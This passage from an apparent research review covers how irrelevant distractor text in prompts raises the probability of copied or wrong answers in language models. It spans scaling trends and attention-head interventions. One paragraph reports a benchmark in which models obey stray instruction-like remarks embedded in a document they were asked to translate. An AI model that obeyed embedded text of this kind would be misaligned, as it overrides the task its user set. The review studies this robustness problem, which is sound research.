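| City of a company's headquarters | 45% → 46% | 0.15% → 6% | 9.0 → 3.6 |
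| Continent of a landmark | 36% → 28% | 0.9% → 7% | 5.7 → 1.8 |
| Color of a fruit's inside | 12% → 17% | 2% → 7% | 2.4 → 1.0 |

The distractor's logit rose by only 1.2 for the fruits, compared with 4.5 for the capitals. But the correct answer's initial lead over the distractor was so small for the fruits that the distractor ended up two-fifths as probable as the correct answer. The amount of entrainment is therefore a poor guide to the number of copied answers unless one also knows the initial lead.

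Zheng and Shi also found that the size of the effect depends on the relation. In their tests, 92% of prompts about associations, such as countries and capitals, met their criteria for a harmful distractor, compared with only 49% of prompts about attributes, such as color and size. Judging by Niu and colleagues' results, most of these margins probably stayed positive for capitals.

The random-word results also show roughly what the model says instead of the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word lowered the correct token's probability by about 5 percentage points, but the random word's own probability rose by only 0.3 points. More than nine-tenths of the lost probability therefore went to other tokens. Some of these may have started an acceptable answer in different words, so some of the loss may not represent new errors. Still, few of the resulting errors can have been copies of the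 random word.

The gap was similar with irrelevant facts. The correct token lost about 3 points and the distractor gained about 0.24. This comparison is less clear because other words in the sentence might have gained too. The pattern also doesn't hold for every model. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, irrelevant facts raised the correct token's probability from 27% to 34%, as well as raising the distractor's.

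### Whole sentences

Models usually answer in sentences, while the measure above covers only one token. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, extended it to sentences that appear in the prompt. One of their prompts states that Paris is part of France and then asks which country Tokyo is in. They measure how much more likely the model becomes to repeat the sentence about Paris as its answer:

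1. They give the model the question without the context, followed by the sentence about Paris one token at a time. At each step, they record the log-probability of the sentence's next token.
2. They do the same with the context in front of the question.
3. They average the log-probabilities over the sentence in each case and subtract the first average from the second.

Averaging makes long and short sentences comparable. Without it, a long sentence would get a larger total just because it has more tokens.

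Liu and Chu tested 26 models from seven families and found that sentences, including false ones, became more probable as answers when they appeared in the prompt. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the log-probability of factual statements rose by an average of 2.02 per token. This makes each token about 7.5 times as probable (e^2.02, a geometric average) and a six-token sentence about 180,000 times as probable.

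The models may still have rarely repeated the sentence, since a sentence with a one-in-a-billion chance would remain very unlikely after such an increase. The procedure also supplies the beginning of the sentence. Once the model has received "Paris is part", the earlier copy of those words is an ideal cue for an induction head to promote "of". A high score could therefore come mostly from continuing a repetition that the model would never have started by itself. The first token's score would be better evidence of whether the model would start one.

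Liu and Chu also looked at sentences that were not in the prompt. True and false statements raised each other's probability, so "Paris is part of France" could make "Tokyo is part of France" more likely. That answer is wrong and contains the distractor's word "France", but a search for exact copies of the earlier sentence would miss it. The models' accuracy also fell, but Liu and Chu scored it by checking whether the response contained the correct answer, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers that repeat the context from other wrong answers.

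They found a less direct influence on opinion questions. They took the questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and put an opinion on a different subject before each one, such as an opinion about having immigrants as neighbors before a question about the importance of family. When a model had given a supportive answer without context, it stayed supportive 82% of the time after an unrelated supportive opinion and 73% of the time after an unrelated opposing one.

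A model can change its position in this way without borrowing any words. But a supportive model kept its position only 94% of the time even when the context was its own earlier answer, so part of the change must come from adding text at all or from the automatic scoring, which judged each answer by its similarity to a supporting and an opposing statement.

### Wrong answers drawn from the distractor but not found in it

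A distractor can also promote words that it doesn't contain. Niu and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the false statement that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. The beginning of "Abuja" remained the most likely answer, but "Berlin", which wasn't in the prompt, came second, ahead of "Moscow" in fourth.

*Stochastic Chameleons* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studied such cases on a large scale. In one example, the question asks for the original language of *A Secret*. Llama-3 answers "French" without context, but "Japanese" when given a context about the Honda Civic. Cheng and colleagues propose that the question determines the kind of answer (a language), while the distractor supplies a feature (Honda's home country). The model combines the two into an answer that appears in neither the question nor the distractor.

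They used 39 sets of factual questions, about 27,600 questions in all. They combined each question with up to 100 statements from each set, which gave 106 million prompts. These are the results for their three main models:

| Model | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 47.2% | 43.1% | 38.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.2% | 35.3% | 48.0% |
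| Pythia 6.9B | 30.9% | 28.0% | 57.1% |

Accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 points, but more than a third of the answers changed. For Llama-3, 11.5% of all prompts went from a right answer to a wrong one, and 7.4% went from wrong to right. Another 19% went from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer. The change in accuracy is only the difference between the first two groups, so it greatly understates how much an irrelevant sentence affects the output. The models got most of these questions wrong even without the distractor, which probably made their answers easier to change.

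To identify answers that came from the context, Cheng and colleagues looked for tokens that were among the model's top three with the context but outside its top ten without it. Such a token was the model's first choice in about a quarter of the prompts for Llama-3 and Mistral, and in a third for Pythia. They then examined 500 of these candidates by hand:

- 81.6% reflected an identifiable feature of the context.
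- 84.4% were the kind of answer that the question called for.
- 71.0% met both conditions, as "Japanese" does.

Some candidates had no apparent connection with the context. For instance, the candidates after a statement about Grant Green and jazz included "Bee" and "Beach". A distractor can evidently change an answer even when nothing recognizable from the distractor appears in it.

The 71% describes candidates from the top three, which were not always the model's final answer and were sometimes correct. It also includes literal copying, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a special case of the same process, so it should not be read as the share of errors that were not copied. For example, if the context mentions that somebody's mother tongue is French, and the question asks for the original language of *Puss in Boots*, the model may answer "French" because the word is in the context. Cheng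 and colleagues report that copying was frequent when the context contained a word of the kind the question asked for, but the 71% doesn't separate these cases from ones like "Japanese".

An intervention supports the claim that the context caused these answers. Cheng and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for which Llama-3's first choice had come from the context, and blocked attention from the last position to the context in two of the model's layers. The model switched to an answer based on the question for 465 of the prompts. The average probability of the context-based answer fell by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 4.5 points when they blocked attention in two randomly chosen layers. A check for the distractor's exact words would therefore miss answers that depend on reading the distractor.

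### Counting copied numbers in arithmetic

Arithmetic should be easier to check, because you can often tell from a wrong answer which numbers the model used. In the problem about Elsa and Anna's apples, an answer of 16 suggests that the model added Liz's 4 peaches. But most studies report only accuracy and a few examples, and few count how often the model used the distractor's number.

*CMATH* (2023), a test based on Chinese elementary school mathematics, would have suited a count of wrong answers that contain the distractor's words, since each of its distractors contains exactly one number. In its examples, ChatGPT reasons from the added information while GPT-4 ignores it. *BanglaMATH* uses the same kind of distractor, and in its examples Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 change their reasoning to fit the irrelevant details. These examples show that the error occurs, but not what share of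 the wrong answers it explains.

Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026), in *DAGGER*, come somewhat closer by comparing types of distractor. They added irrelevant information to Bangla word problems, which gave 3,685 new problems, and grouped the error rates of different kinds of model by what they had added:

| Added information | Range of error rates |
|---|---|
| The same kind of object, but belonging to someone else | 46–94% |
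| Another property of an object in the problem | 24–81% |
| An event with no effect on the total, such as a canceled purchase | 27–86% |

The first type did the most harm, as one would expect if models were adding up every quantity of the right kind. However, the error rate also includes arithmetic errors and mistakes the model would have made without the distractor. Al Nazi and colleagues also trained models to write each solution as a graph that labels every quantity as relevant or as a distractor. A program then does the calculation from the graph, so researchers could count the distractors used in it.

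Yang and colleagues' path accuracy measure on GSM-DC doesn't count extra quantities separately from missing steps. Lee and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, simple arithmetic problems with misleading text added, and found that it attended much more to the distractor tokens when it got the answer wrong. This is a correlation, and a model may also attend closely to a number when ruling it out.

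A more direct test would be to change the distractor's number and see whether the wrong answer changes with it. If Liz had 40 peaches instead of 4, a model that adds the peaches to the apples should answer 52 instead of 16. A model that answers 13 both times isn't using the number of peaches. Repeating this over a whole benchmark would give the missing count without access to the model's internals.

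### When the extra sentence helps

A distractor sentence can make both its own words and the right answer more likely. In an example from Niu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", which make sense if the sentence is a figure of speech. When the prompt followed a sentence stating that the primary language in Russia is Russian, the top continuations were "Spanish", "Spain" and the beginning of "Castilian". The added sentence makes clear that the answer should be a language, though it contains no information about Argentina.

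On questions about countries and their languages, related facts raised the correct token's average probability from 23% to 56%. Facts about other subjects raised it just as much, but random words lowered it from 22% to 18%. This suggests that the model didn't need an example about languages. Any plain statement of fact may have been enough to show that the text was factual rather than figurative.

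The margin does not reflect this improvement. Related facts raised the logit of the right language by 3.5 and that of the wrong language by 3.9, so the average margin narrowed slightly, from 6.5 to 6.2. The right answer became more probable because continuations like "love" and "football", which the margin leaves out, became less probable.

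## Do larger models copy irrelevant text less?

If larger models copy irrelevant text less, developers may not need a separate fix for it. Two studies from 2026 tested whether they do, and their results partly conflict.

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured the entrainment of single tokens in seven Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They checked the results on six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Each question came from the LRE facts and followed one of four kinds of context.

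They then fitted a power law to the results for each kind of context:

> E(N) = a × N^b

Here E is the entrainment, N is the number of parameters and a is a constant. The exponent b measures how entrainment changes with size. If b is zero, size makes no difference. A model ten times as large has 10^−0.33, or 0.47, times the entrainment if b is −0.33, and 1.66 times the entrainment if b is +0.22.

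The table gives the exponents for Cerebras-GPT and the average values for its smallest and largest models. The examples are contexts for the question "The capital of Germany is".

| Context | Exponent | Entrainment | Margin lost to the context | Margin left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −0.33 | 9.69 → 2.30 | 6.50 → 1.07 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | −0.13 | 7.06 → 3.90 | 5.71 → 0.55 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
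| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | +0.09 | 3.02 → 4.61 | 2.97 → 4.44 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random: "Telescope." | +0.22 | 0.82 → 1.97 | 0.73 → 2.18 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

Larger models were therefore less likely to copy "Munich" or "Paris" but more likely to copy "mammals" or "Telescope". Pythia's exponents had the same signs and were somewhat closer to zero: −0.26, −0.09, +0.08 and +0.16.

### More copying but fewer copied answers

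Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. The distractor's logit does rise more in larger models, but the last column of the table shows that the correct answer's lead still grew with model size. The correct answer already had a bigger lead in larger models before the distractor was added, and this more than made up for the extra loss to copying. At the average margins, "Telescope" would be about 1/250 as likely as "Berlin" in the smallest model and 1/3,800 as likely in the largest.

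However, the lead over random words did not always keep growing with model size. In Cerebras-GPT, it was 8.24 at both 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. In Pythia, it was still rising, from 7.70 at 2.8 billion parameters to 9.15 at 12 billion.

The entrainment trends also weaken among the larger Cerebras-GPT models. Between 2.7 and 13 billion parameters, the fitted power law predicts that counterfactual entrainment falls by 40%, but it fell by only 7%. Random-word entrainment rose by 12%, compared with a predicted rise of about 40%. The Pythia models followed their fitted curves much more closely over a similar range. It is hard to tell from seven models in one family and six in the other whether the trends level off, so they may not hold for models a hundred times as large.

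Entrainment can also change because the logit without context changes. For the counterfactual distractors, this starting logit rose from 3.65 to 6.19 across the Cerebras-GPT models, which accounts for about a third of the fall in entrainment. Larger models presumably encode that Munich is a German city, so they give "Munich" a higher logit even when the context doesn't mention it. The starting logit for counterfactual distractors rose at five of the six steps in model size, although Kukreja and colleagues report no consistent trend in the distractors' starting logits.

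About half of the rise in random-word entrainment in Cerebras-GPT came from a lower starting logit. In Pythia, random-word entrainment rose from 1.68 to 2.78 even though the starting logit barely changed, so changes in the starting logit are unlikely to fully explain the increase in copying.

### Whole sentences in newer models

Liu and Chu looked for trends with model size in 20 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from four newer families: Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. As in their other experiments, they measured how much more probable a whole sentence becomes as an answer after it has appeared in the prompt.

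For opinion statements, this increase got smaller as models grew. In Qwen3, the increase in log-probability per token fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. Appearing in the prompt therefore made each token of the sentence about 50 times as probable in the smaller model and 29 times as probable in the larger one. The trend is real but gradual, and if it followed a power law, the exponent would be only about −0.04.

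The increase also shrank with model size for true statements from the LRE dataset, such as "Paris is part of France" before a question about Tokyo, but it grew slightly for false ones.

The context raised the probability of sentences that were not in the prompt more in larger models, the opposite of the trend for repeated opinions. When the context was an opinion on another subject, a supportive answer to the actual question became more probable by 0.06 per token in the smallest Qwen3 model and by 0.27 in the 32-billion-parameter one. The increase was greater for sentences that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, rising from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest model of each family to 0.8–1.0 in the largest.

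Liu and Chu infer that small models rely more on copying tokens, while large models rely more on the topic and style of the context. This is plausible, but the last group of sentences doesn't separate copying from the influence of topic and style well. That group included the opposite opinion on the context's subject. Opinions for and against having immigrants as neighbors are likely to share words such as "immigrants" and "neighbors", so copying individual words could account for some of the increase.

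### What "counterfactual" means in each study

The studies use "counterfactual" for two different situations:

| Study | False statement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | The capital of Germany is Moscow. | What is the capital of Nigeria? |
| Kukreja and colleagues | The capital of Germany is Munich. | What is the capital of Germany? |
| Liu and Chu | Tokyo is part of France. | Which country is Tokyo in? |

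In the first case, the statement is false but irrelevant to the question, and Niu and colleagues say their setting does not present a conflict. In the other two, the statement answers the question wrongly, so the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Better and Worse with Scale* describes its contexts as following the method of Niu and colleagues, but its examples differ from theirs on this point.

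A false answer to the question is still relevant to it. A model that answers "Munich" may be relying on what the user told it, which is sometimes right, for instance when a document contains newer information than the training data. The steepest fall in the scaling study therefore shows that larger models more often answer from their training data when a statement contradicts it, not that they are better at ignoring distractors.

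Little research has measured how model size affects the copying of irrelevant falsehoods, such as a false claim about Moscow placed before a question about Nigeria. Niu and colleagues saw no difference in their findings between GPT-2 XL (about 1.5 billion parameters) and Llama-2 (13 billion), but they did not set out to measure a trend with size.

### Why the two size studies disagree

The studies agree that true statements of the same kind as the question, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is part of France", had less effect on larger models. They disagree about text on another subject and false answers to the question. In one study, larger models copied text on another subject more and false answers less, while the other study found the opposite for both.

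Part of the reason may be that probability has an upper limit, so a sentence that is already likely without the context has less room to become more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sentence averages a log-probability of −4.0 per token in a small model and −3.4 in a large one, because the large model is better at predicting text in general. If both models repeat the sentence almost perfectly once it is in the prompt, both averages rise to nearly zero. The increase is then about 4.0 in the small model and 3.4 in the large one, even though they copy equally well.

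The same limit could explain why false statements behaved differently. Without the context, a larger model gives "France" a lower probability as the location of Tokyo, so that probability has more room to rise. Liu and Chu plot only the increase for each model size. Plotting the probabilities with and without the context separately would show how much of the trend comes from this limit.

Averaging over a sentence can also hide a model's resistance to one false word. In "Tokyo is part of France", most of the tokens repeat the wording and only the last word is false. A large model could strongly resist "France" and still get a high average. The token measure scores only "Munich", so it measures such resistance directly.

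The models differ too. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia are older and have at most 13 billion parameters, while the newer families go up to 72 billion and were trained differently. Neither study used the other's measure on its own models, so it is impossible to say how much this matters. Scoring only the first token of the Qwen3 models' answers, after both random words and full sentences, would help separate the effect of the measure from that of the models.

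### Do copying and filtering both get stronger?

Kukreja and colleagues explain the opposite trends with two abilities that both improve with size: pattern matching, which reproduces tokens from the context regardless of their meaning, and semantic filtering, which suppresses information that doesn't fit what the model knows. On this account, larger models copy a false claim about Germany less because filtering outweighs pattern matching. They copy a random word more because it has no meaning to check.

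This explanation fits the signs of the exponents but does not easily explain the result for irrelevant facts. "Dolphins are mammals" and "The capital of France is Paris" are both meaningful, true sentences, yet entrainment rose with model size for the first kind and fell for the second. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that a grammatical sentence partly engages the filter, which would explain why the exponent is smaller for irrelevant facts than for random words. But an exponent measures proportional change, and in logits, entrainment rose more for irrelevant facts (1.59) than for random words (1.15).

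Whether larger models copy less may instead depend on whether the context resembles the question. After reading "The capital of France is Paris", a small model may repeat "Paris" when it next has to name a capital, while a larger one may treat the sentence as an example of the task and give the right capital. In Cerebras-GPT, related facts raised the correct answer's logit by 1.35 in the smallest model and 3.34 in the largest, which is consistent with larger models learning more from the example. If larger models do learn this way, copying of "Paris" could decline without any filter that checks whether statements are true or appropriate.

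Choosing between these explanations would require looking inside models of several sizes, which neither study did. Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only behavior, and they leave open whether copying and filtering come from separate circuits. Liu and Chu searched for the attention heads behind copying, but only in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so their search can't show how the role of those heads changes with model size. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues caution that their findings about heads need separate validation in substantially larger models.

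### Larger models on practical tasks

Results from accuracy tests are mixed. In Lee and colleagues' tests with random documents, Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost 23% of its average score, while the 30-billion-parameter model in the same series lost 15%. They also compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that larger models lost less, though the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models had nearly identical losses. But with hard negatives, Gemini-2.5-Pro lost 38%, slightly more than the lighter Gemini-2.5-Flash, which lost 35%.

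In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep their original answer when given irrelevant context. Among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the correlation between size and keeping the answer was 0.02 on simple facts and 0.14 on questions with passages from Wikipedia. It was −0.20 on a fact-checking dataset, but that dataset has only about 17 examples with irrelevant context. The model's initial confidence in its answer correlated more strongly with keeping it, at 0.35 and 0.37 on the first two datasets. This is consistent with the token-level results, in which a large initial lead protected the correct answer.

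Larger models can do worse when the irrelevant text looks like an instruction. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a task such as translating a document that contained three stray remarks, for example "Output as JSON". A model passed if it did the task and ignored all three remarks. With explicit reasoning turned off, the pass rate fell from 66% for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 38% for the largest (235 billion). These models failed by obeying the remarks, which does not necessarily involve copying their words. Larger models may obey them more often because they are better at recognizing instructions.

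### What is known about frontier models

The frontier models that Su and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, generally did better than the others but still followed some of the stray remarks. The benchmark results showed that a clearly irrelevant clause lowers recent frontier models' accuracy very little on grade-school problems. Neither result measures how much a distractor raises the probability of its own words.

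The more direct evidence on false statements about a question's subject does not fit a simple extension of the scaling trend. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 factual questions, such as a sentence naming the wrong director of a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the false answer 98–99% of the time. The models did not know many of the answers, but the rate was at least 97% even for the most popular third of the subjects.

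On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the three models to use their own knowledge and warned them that the document might contain errors. They then followed the false sentence only 6–12% of the time. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge and had been following the prompt instead. The original result is therefore better evidence of how these models interpret a request than of involuntary copying.

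The largest model in the studies of entrainment has 13 billion parameters for single tokens and 72 billion for whole sentences. Niu and colleagues left out the Llama-3.1 models with 70 and 405 billion parameters because they lacked the resources to run them. The weights of both are public, so a group with enough computing power could repeat the random-word test on them to see whether the rise seen in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia continues.

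## Which attention heads raise the probability of distractor words?

Researchers find the heads that promote a distractor by altering heads and measuring the effect on the model's output. They first did this for tasks in which copying a word from the prompt gives the right answer, and found that a head can affect copying without copying anything itself.

### Copying the right name

The best-studied task uses GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Both names are in the prompt, so it has to copy one and not the other. Wang and colleagues traced this ability to a circuit of 26 heads in 2023. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) describe and extend their work in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The circuit works roughly like this:

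1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. At the end of the prompt, inhibition heads read this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads, called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it, which raises its logit.

Only the name movers copy the answer into the final position. But switching off the inhibition heads would also make "John" more likely, because the name movers would then attend to it more.

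Some heads reduce copying. Kukreja and colleagues contrast copying heads with a copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues analyzed in 2023. This kind of head lowers the logit of a token it attends to when the model was already predicting that token. If such heads respond to distractors, the measured entrainment is what remains after this suppression. A search for heads whose removal reduces copying would miss them, because removing them would increase copying.

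Nainani and colleagues tested the name circuit on prompts that repeat the correct name. They added "Mary was happy" to the middle of the prompt, and then a further sentence about Mary. The additions reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" from 3.48 to 2.12 and then to 1.23, so repetition doesn't simply promote a word. The probability of "Mary", considering only the two names, fell from 97% to 89% and then to 77%.

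The model still used the same 26 heads, but the inhibition heads now received a signal that both names were repeated, and they partly suppressed the correct name. The effect of repeating a word therefore depends on how other heads respond to the repetition. These prompts repeat a name already in the text, so they don't show how the circuit handles an unrelated third person.

The same experiments show that an intervention can mislead by improving the answer in a way that the intact model does not use. When Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit by itself on the prompts with three mentions of Mary, the margin was 3.17, much better than the whole model's 1.23. To isolate the circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average values. This hid the repetitions of "Mary" from the duplicate-token heads, so only "John" looked like a duplicate.

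### A search with on-off gates

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total. Testing them one at a time can miss heads that compensate for each other, and testing every combination is impossible because there are 2^1,024 of them. Niu and colleagues instead used gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, to choose which heads to switch off. The model's own parameters stay fixed throughout. The search works as follows:

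1. Each head gets a gate, which either leaves the head on or sets its output to zero.
2. Each gate has an adjustable score, α. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−α), turns this score into the probability that the gate switches its head off. A score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a score of −4 gives about 2%.
3. At each training step, the search adds random noise to every score, divides the result by a number called the temperature and applies the sigmoid function. This gives a value between 0 and 1. If the value is above one half, the head goes off.
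4. The search runs the model with these gates, computes a loss and adjusts all 1,024 scores to reduce it.

The noise makes the search try many combinations of heads. Drawing the gates this way is called the Gumbel-sigmoid trick. It also helps with gradient descent, which relies on how a small change in each score would affect the loss. A small change usually doesn't flip an on-off gate, so the gradient would be zero. The search therefore runs the model with each gate rounded to 0 or 1, but computes the gradient as if the gate had not been rounded.

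Zheng and Shi, who use the same kind of search, write the loss in a form equivalent to this:

> loss = −(margin with heads off − original margin) + λ × (average probability of switching a head off)

The first term rewards a wider margin. The second penalizes switching off many heads, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Niu and colleagues have the same aims, but their printed formula reverses the penalty, probably because of a notation error. Their gates multiply each head's output, so a gate of 1 leaves the head on, yet the penalty grows as more gates approach 1.

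The penalty is also weak. Niu and colleagues set λ to 1 and average over 1,024 heads, so in the intended version, switching off one more head adds only about 0.001 to the loss. Doing so lowers the total loss if it widens the margin by more than 0.001 logits, for any reason. Nothing makes the search stop when the margin returns to its level without the distractor. Niu and colleagues do favor smaller sets when they choose which stage of the search to keep, with a penalty of 0.1 logits per head.

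### Country capitals

For questions about country capitals, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. Niu and colleagues tested them on prompts they had held back from the search, in which the distractor was a true fact about another country's capital. These are the average logits:

| Model and prompt | Correct token | Distractor token | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on, no distractor | 19.51 | 8.75 | 10.76 |
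| All heads on, with distractor | 20.68 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| 36 heads off, no distractor | 19.49 | 7.87 | 11.62 |
| 36 heads off, with distractor | 21.21 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

With all heads on, the distractor raised the logit of the wrong city by 4.24. Turning off the 36 heads cut this increase to 0.14, removing about 97% of the entrainment. The wrong city's average rank among all possible next tokens fell from 37.5 to about 1,290.

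Switching off the heads did more than undo the copying. The added fact had also helped the correct answer, raising its logit from 19.51 to 20.68, so removing only the copying would have left a margin of 20.68 − 8.75, or 11.93. The final margin of 13.20 is about 1.3 logits higher, and this excess is unexplained. The final margin is about 2.4 logits above the 10.76 that the model had without any distractor, but that difference includes the added fact's benefit to the correct answer.

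Part of the excess appears even when the prompt contains no distractor. In that case, switching off the 36 heads lowered the wrong city's logit from 8.75 to 7.87 and left the correct city's almost unchanged. At least some of these heads must therefore raise the logits of wrong capitals in general, perhaps because they promote city names whenever the prompt asks for a city.

These heads also affect words that aren't in the prompt. In the earlier example with Moscow as Germany's capital and a question about Nigeria, switching off the 36 heads moved "Moscow" from 4th to 68th place and "Berlin" from 2nd to 53rd. The prompt doesn't mention "Berlin", so a head that only repeated words from the prompt would have no direct effect on it.

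The excess is much larger for some other relations. For the inside color of fruits, the average margin was only about 2.4 without a distractor, but it was 11.16 with one after Niu and colleagues switched off the 56 heads that the search had found for this relation. At these margins, a wrong color such as white is about 1/11 as likely as the right one in the first case and about 1/70,000 as likely in the second. Removing copying alone cannot explain this difference. Switching off these heads seems to suppress the other colors as well, which lowers the search's loss just as much.

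### The cost to other abilities

If the heads do more than copy distractors, switching them off could damage other abilities. Niu and colleagues switched off the 36 capital heads and tested the model on two-digit addition, unscrambling words, and translating words into French. They counted an answer as right if it was among the model's top three tokens. Addition stayed at 100%. The largest drop on the other two tasks was 3 percentage points, from 94.6% to 91.6%, for unscrambling with two examples in the prompt.

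The published table for other factual relations appears to contain an error, because the top-three and top-ten accuracies after removal are identical for all 15 relations. Top-ten accuracy mostly changed by 3 points or less, but it fell from 97% to 83% for the continents of landmarks.

The share of questions for which the correct answer was the top token changed more. It fell from 72% to 54.5% for the countries of landmarks and from 67% to 53.5% for the kind of person best suited to a task, but rose from 37% to 60% for the languages of countries. Niu and colleagues consider this measure unreliable because many questions have several good answers. For example, the dataset lists only red as the outside color of apples, but the model may output green. That could explain some of the changes, but the drop for the countries of landmarks deserves more attention because a landmark is usually in just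 one country.

Zheng and Shi found a clearer loss of accuracy when they switched off 80 heads selected using only country capitals. With no distractor in the prompt, average top-three accuracy on other relations fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. A few relations accounted for most of the drop. For instance, accuracy in naming a star's constellation fell from 85.6% to 41.7%. They suggest that searching on a single relation selects heads the model needs for ordinary recall along with those that promote distractors.

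### Does each relation have its own heads?

The search gave a different set of heads for each of the 15 relations that Niu and colleagues studied, ranging from 30 heads for the languages of countries to 110 for the companies behind products. They conclude that entrainment heads are specific to a relation or task, although they also report some overlap in function. They tested this by switching off the 36 capital heads while the model answered questions about other relations. A selection of the resulting margins:

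| Relation | Heads found | No distractor | With distractor | Its own heads off | Capital heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of a country | 30 | 6.5 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| Largest city of a country | 33 | 10.7 | 8.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
| Continent of a landmark | 52 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 9.1 | 8.1 |
| Inside color of a fruit | 56 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Headquarters of a company | 90 | 9.0 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 6.8 |
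| Company behind a product | 110 | 9.2 | 3.6 | 16.5 | 7.4 |

(The margins without a distractor are averages over all of Niu and colleagues' prompts, and the others come from their test prompts.)

Switching off the capital heads widened the margin for all 14 other relations, including those unrelated to countries. In four of the six rows above, the margin exceeded its level without a distractor. Switching off each relation's own heads widened it more, but in some cases there were also far more of them. Switching off 110 heads chosen for one relation should widen its margin more than switching off 36 chosen for another, even if all the relations shared the same copying mechanism, so a fair comparison needs sets of equal size.

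Comparing sets of heads also requires a measure of how much the search varies by chance. Niu and colleagues ran it five more times on country capitals and found between 60 and 96 heads, compared with 36 in the main experiment. Two runs that found 70 and 92 heads had only about 39 in common. That is much more overlap than chance would produce, but the runs still differ enough that two different sets don't necessarily reflect two different mechanisms. They note that the heads they found may belong to a larger circuit, or that other heads may serve as backups.

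### Evidence for a shared core

Zheng and Shi addressed the problem of size in October 2026 by giving every set 80 heads. They divided their 19 kinds of relation into four families: associations, attributes, parts and wholes, and categories. They then searched for heads on one relation, on a whole family or on a mixture of all 19, and measured how much of the lost margin each set restored:

> recovery = (margin with heads off − margin with distractor) / (margin without distractor − margin with distractor)

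A recovery of 1 means that the margin is back where it was before the distractor, and a higher value means that it has gone past that point. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| The 80 heads switched off | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a mixture of all relations ("shared") | 1.464 |
| Found on the same relation as the question | 1.404 |
| Found on the same family | 1.306 |
| Found on the same family, with the 80 shared heads excluded | 0.959 |
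| Rarely found by searches on single relations | 0.082 |
| Chosen at random | −0.091 |

The shared set did slightly better than heads chosen for the specific relation. It also did not harm recall on prompts without distractors, where average top-three accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.1%. On a harder test, in which the model had to learn invented pairings from the prompt, top-ten accuracy fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. The shared heads may therefore help the model read the prompt.

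Heads found on one relation also worked on others, though less well. They restored 1.404 of the lost margin on their own relation, 0.956 on other relations in the same family, and 0.838 on relations in different families, which is about 60% of the first figure. Testing on the same relation therefore made more difference than testing within the same family. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of shared heads and heads that depend on the relation, and they saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

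As evidence for a shared core, they report that 75 of the 80 shared heads appeared in at least one of the 19 single-relation sets. But each of those sets contains 80 of the model's 1,024 heads, so about 63 of any 80 heads would do so by chance. Stronger evidence is that the shared set had 33 heads in common with the average single-relation set, or 41% of each set, compared with about 6 by chance. Repeated searches on a single relation can differ from each other almost as much, since in the least similar pair of Niu and colleagues' repeated searches, the common heads made up 42% of the larger set.

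The recovery of 0.959 from switching off only unshared heads is harder to reconcile with a single core. Zheng and Shi could switch off either of two non-overlapping sets of 80 heads and recover at least nearly all of the lost margin. Switching off the shared heads is enough to counteract the distractor, but switching off other heads can also do it.

The effect is also spread over many heads. Switching off only the top 20 shared heads restored 0.207 of the lost margin, while switching off the top 40 restored 0.724. If a few heads did most of the copying, switching off the first 20 would have produced a large gain and switching off the rest would have added little.

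### A smaller shared set at the level of sentences

Liu and Chu had reached a similar conclusion in June 2026 using a different method. In each of six models, they searched for heads separately on 16 relations and counted a head as shared if at least 8 of the 16 searches selected it. Between 2% and 4% of each model's heads met this threshold, whereas practically none would have if each search had picked a tenth of the heads at random.

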